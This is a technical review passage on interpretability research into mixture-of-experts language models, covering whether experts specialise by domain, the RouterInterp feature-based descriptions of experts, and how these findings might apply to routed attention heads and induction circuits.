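Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that specialise in subjects and found very few. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as maths, physics, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they took the number of experts the model runs per token and listed that many, choosing those with the highest average router probability. The overlap between two domains, measured as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged about 0.87 in all three models. In most layers, between one and five experts were near the top in nearly every domain, and these "standing committees" received up to 70% of the routing weight.

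However, these figures come from the last token of each question. If all the prompts end with the same words, the router handles the same token in the same role in all nine domains, so similar selections are unsurprising. An expert that runs on "mitochondria" or "plaintiff" in the middle of a question would not show up in these figures.

The committees also change with the type of text. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web pages in ten languages and again found small dominant groups, but mostly with different members. For the web pages, they list committees for 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 28 members in total. Only eight of these also belong to the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance would give about one, so some experts seem to be used heavily on both types of text.

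DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 39% of the questions correctly when intact, but 12%, 9% and 3% after the researchers suppressed the committee in a shallow, a middle and a deep layer. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must have lost more than knowledge of the subjects. In over a third of cases it gave no answer. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare suppressing a committee with suppressing random experts.

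Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied routing across complete texts by running 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three routed models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, as did solutions to different problems by the same model. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model shared a much larger proportion.

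An overlap of about 60% is what chance would produce between two lists of 24 experts out of 32. The comparison between conditions is more informative, and it suggests that the author of a solution affects routing about as much as the problem does. This fits well with the idea that experts handle narrow tasks. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets would run more often for an author who uses a lot of LaTeX, whatever the problem is about.

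The same work also found that expert selection can differ between reading and writing, which affects how researchers should collect routing data. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the selections diverged as it wrote its answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error by less than 10% on prompts, but by much more when the texts included answers. The effect was weaker without the special formatting that chat models add to prompts. Wang, Xu and colleagues took all their data from prompts, so they could have missed experts that matter only when a model writes.

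### Experts with several unrelated specialities

*RouterInterp* offers an explanation for why experts look specialised in some studies and not in others. It proposes that the router sends each expert several narrow, largely unrelated kinds of text. A description of an expert would then have to list them all, and a search for a single theme would fail.

The method builds this list from the features of a sparse autoencoder:

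1. For each token, measure how far the expert's router score is above or below the score it must beat to be selected.
2. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to this margin.
3. Keep the 45 features that best distinguish tokens sent to the expert from other tokens, assigning each feature to one expert at most.
4. For each feature, collect passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and passages where the feature is active but the router doesn't.
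5. Have a language model turn these passages into one description.

For steps 2 and 3, let m_i be the margin for expert i, z_f the strength of feature f, and d_f the feature's direction in the residual stream. Then

$$c_{i,f}=z_f\,d_f^{\top}\nabla m_i,\qquad S_{i,f}=\mathbb{E}\big[c_{i,f}^{+}\mid i\text{ selected}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[c_{i,f}^{+}\mid i\text{ not selected}\big]$$

where the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. The subtraction removes features that support the expert regardless of the outcome. If a feature adds 2.0 to the margin on average when the router selects the expert and 1.9 when it doesn't, its score is only 0.1.

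A second language model then used the descriptions to predict whether the router had selected the expert in each of 100 new passages. The router had selected it in 15 of them. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from the passages where the expert has most effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
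| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The descriptions are a clear improvement but still miss many selections. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, 47% of the predicted selections were correct, and the predictions included 64% of the actual selections. The poor result for frequent tokens is a reason for caution about the token lists that Zhang and colleagues used to interpret attention experts, although they ranked tokens differently.

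The third row uses the method of Herbst and colleagues. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 in their own test, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. With ten positive and ten negative passages, always answering yes scores 0.67. Their positive passages were also ones where the expert had an unusually large effect, and their scoring was more lenient. A description can be accurate about when an expert has an unusually large effect and still fail to cover most of the times it runs.

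To measure how mixed the experts are, *RouterInterp* sorted feature descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's top 20 features fell into. The average was about 11 in both models, compared with 1 for a single theme and about 17 for random features. For example, one expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises, names of electronic components, the ends of brand names, and punctuation in code. The count probably exaggerates the variety somewhat. One broad subject could cover several clusters, and because each feature can belong to only one expert, related features may end up with different experts.

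The features seem to predict routing better than the written descriptions do. A linear classifier using all the active features scored 0.73 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 in a late layer of OLMoE. It predicted expert selections for individual tokens instead of passages, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the descriptions leave out. Still, it suggests that routing depends on more features than a paragraph can easily describe.

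*RouterInterp* suggests that training mixes unrelated things in one expert because kinds of text that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. The load-balancing loss could also contribute. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the loss favours spreading each subject's tokens over all the experts, so every expert receives some tokens from every subject. This should matter less for OLMoE, whose batches have four million tokens, unless the training software applies the loss to smaller parts of each batch.

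### Domains, tokens and tasks

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they average over different amounts of text.

| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Single neurons, and each expert's strongest passages | Clean neurons and narrow tasks |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Domains, using the last token of each question | Mostly the same experts in every domain |
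| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Complete solutions to maths problems | Routing depends on the author as well as the problem |
| *RouterInterp* | Typical passages where an expert runs | Several unrelated specialities per expert |

Suppose an expert runs only on closing brackets, which are equally common in legal and medical texts. Its specialisation would show up in a study of tokens but not in a study of domains. Findings that experts are active across domains are therefore no evidence against their having narrow tasks. *RouterInterp* found this broad activity in gpt-oss-20b, where most experts received tokens from each of 16 sources, including scientific papers and computer code, roughly in proportion to the source's size.

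An expert's neurons can also be easy to interpret when the router sends it unrelated inputs. For example, an expert could have one set of neurons for bruises and another for resistors, and the router could send it inputs about both. No single topic would then explain why the router chose that expert.

Researchers still disagree about whether a short description captures most of what an expert does. An expert's strongest passages may account for most of its influence or only a small part. Researchers could settle this by testing both kinds of description on the same typical passages and weighting each selection by how much the expert changed the residual stream. If the short descriptions did well under this weighting, the expert's other jobs would matter little to the output.

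### What should carry over to attention heads

The earlier argument that linear routers send similar tokens to similar experts applies directly to heads, because it doesn't depend on what the router selects. For a linear router with matrix W_r, and two tokens with vectors x and x′,

$$\lVert xW_r-x'W_r\rVert\;\le\;\lVert W_r\rVert\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where the size of the matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version and checked it on token pairs in five models. Similar vectors always had similar scores, while very different vectors sometimes had similar scores too. The converted LLaMA3-8B scores heads by the lengths of their queries, which isn't linear, but the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the length of their difference, so a similar bound applies there.

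Load balancing should also affect attention heads much as it affects feed-forward experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick consider tokens whose vectors each combine a shared part with an individual part. If the router responded to the shared part, it would favour the same experts for every token. They show that, when router scores are small, minimising the load-balancing penalty alone makes the router ignore this part. They saw signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, but not in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts by another method. With heads as the experts, a penalty applied to a batch of maths texts would discourage the router from using their shared subject. The router could more easily use differences between tokens within a text, which is another reason to be careful with charts of head loads by subject.

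A router with a more readable formula may not give experts clearer specialities. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave each expert a learned vector, called an anchor, and scored experts by the angle between the anchor and the token's vector. In small models with four layers and 256 experts per layer, this router performed about as well as a linear router with the same training (perplexity 12.57 against 12.45), and the two also scored similarly on measures of specialisation. They conclude that the training method matters more than the router type. The scores are easy to inspect, but an anchor is still a long list of numbers without a label, like a column of a linear router's matrix.

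Other findings are less likely to transfer. Herbst and colleagues report the smallest benefit in Mixtral, which runs 25% of its experts. JetMoE-8B also runs 25% of its attention experts, the big Mixture of Attention Heads model runs 50% of its heads, and the converted LLaMA3-8B runs 75%. If the benefit keeps shrinking as the active share grows, these designs should gain little. They also tend to have fewer units, with 8 to 32 heads or bundles per layer compared with 32 to 128 feed-forward experts in most of the released models above, so each unit would need to cover more kinds of text.

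The neuron test has no direct equivalent for ordinary heads. One could rotate a head's value vectors and undo the rotation in the output matrix:

$$(W_VR)(R^{\top}W_O)=W_VW_O$$

where R is any rotation. The head would behave exactly as before, but every entry of its value vector would have a different meaning. Feed-forward neurons don't have this freedom because a non-linear function acts on them one by one. UMoE's attention experts have such a function, so researchers could run the neuron test on them.

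Each feed-forward expert has its own input and output matrices. The heads in Mixture of Attention Heads share keys and values, and those in Grouped Query Experts share output blocks as well. This sharing limits how far training can separate the heads' functions. A feed-forward expert's output depends only on one token's vector, so a complete description of its inputs could in principle explain everything it does. A head also reads other tokens, so even a perfect description of when the router selects it would leave part of its behaviour unexplained.

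In one respect, heads would be easier to study with the *RouterInterp* method. Its autoencoders describe the residual stream just before each attention layer, so a feature's influence must pass through attention to reach the feed-forward router. A head router reads the residual stream at exactly this point. If w_i is the router column for head i and w_j the column for the head it must beat, then apart from normalisation the contribution of a feature is simply

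$$c_{i,f}=z_f\,d_f^{\top}(w_i-w_j)$$

Applying the method to a model such as JetMoE-8B would still require new autoencoders and a separate analysis of what each head reads from other tokens.

### Does routing feed-forward layers change attention?

Many models with routed heads also route their feed-forward layers, so it matters whether feed-forward routing alone changes attention circuits. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in OLMoE, which has ordinary attention, and in two dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. In each model, Xu removed together the heads that gave the correct source token at least 50 times as much attention as an average token. As a control, Xu removed an equal number of random heads from the same layers. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which the model had to continue a repeated pair.

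| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, dense | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B, dense | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, routed | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

OLMoE's induction circuit is about the same size as those of the two dense models, which differ more from each other. In OLMo 1B, two heads account for almost all of the effect, while in Pythia 1B the effect took 11 removals to reach zero. So there is no sign here that routing feed-forward layers makes induction circuits smaller or larger. But these models differ in more than routing, and the test covers only one skill, which none of them was good at.

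The random control is a concern for OLMoE because it removed almost three-quarters of the model's accuracy. Xu suggests that these layers contain many other heads related to induction. The difference was clearer on ordinary web text, where the selected heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as random ones. Random controls also vary a lot. In a related test with larger groups of heads, OLMoE's accuracy ranged from 3.85% to 15.6% across eight random choices.

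Removing a head can change which feed-forward experts later routers select, which could also explain part of the damage. Repeating the test with the original selections frozen would show how much this matters. For a study of routed heads in a model like JetMoE, the best comparison would therefore be a model with ordinary attention and the same routed feed-forward layers, since comparing it with a fully dense model would mix the effects of the two kinds of routing.
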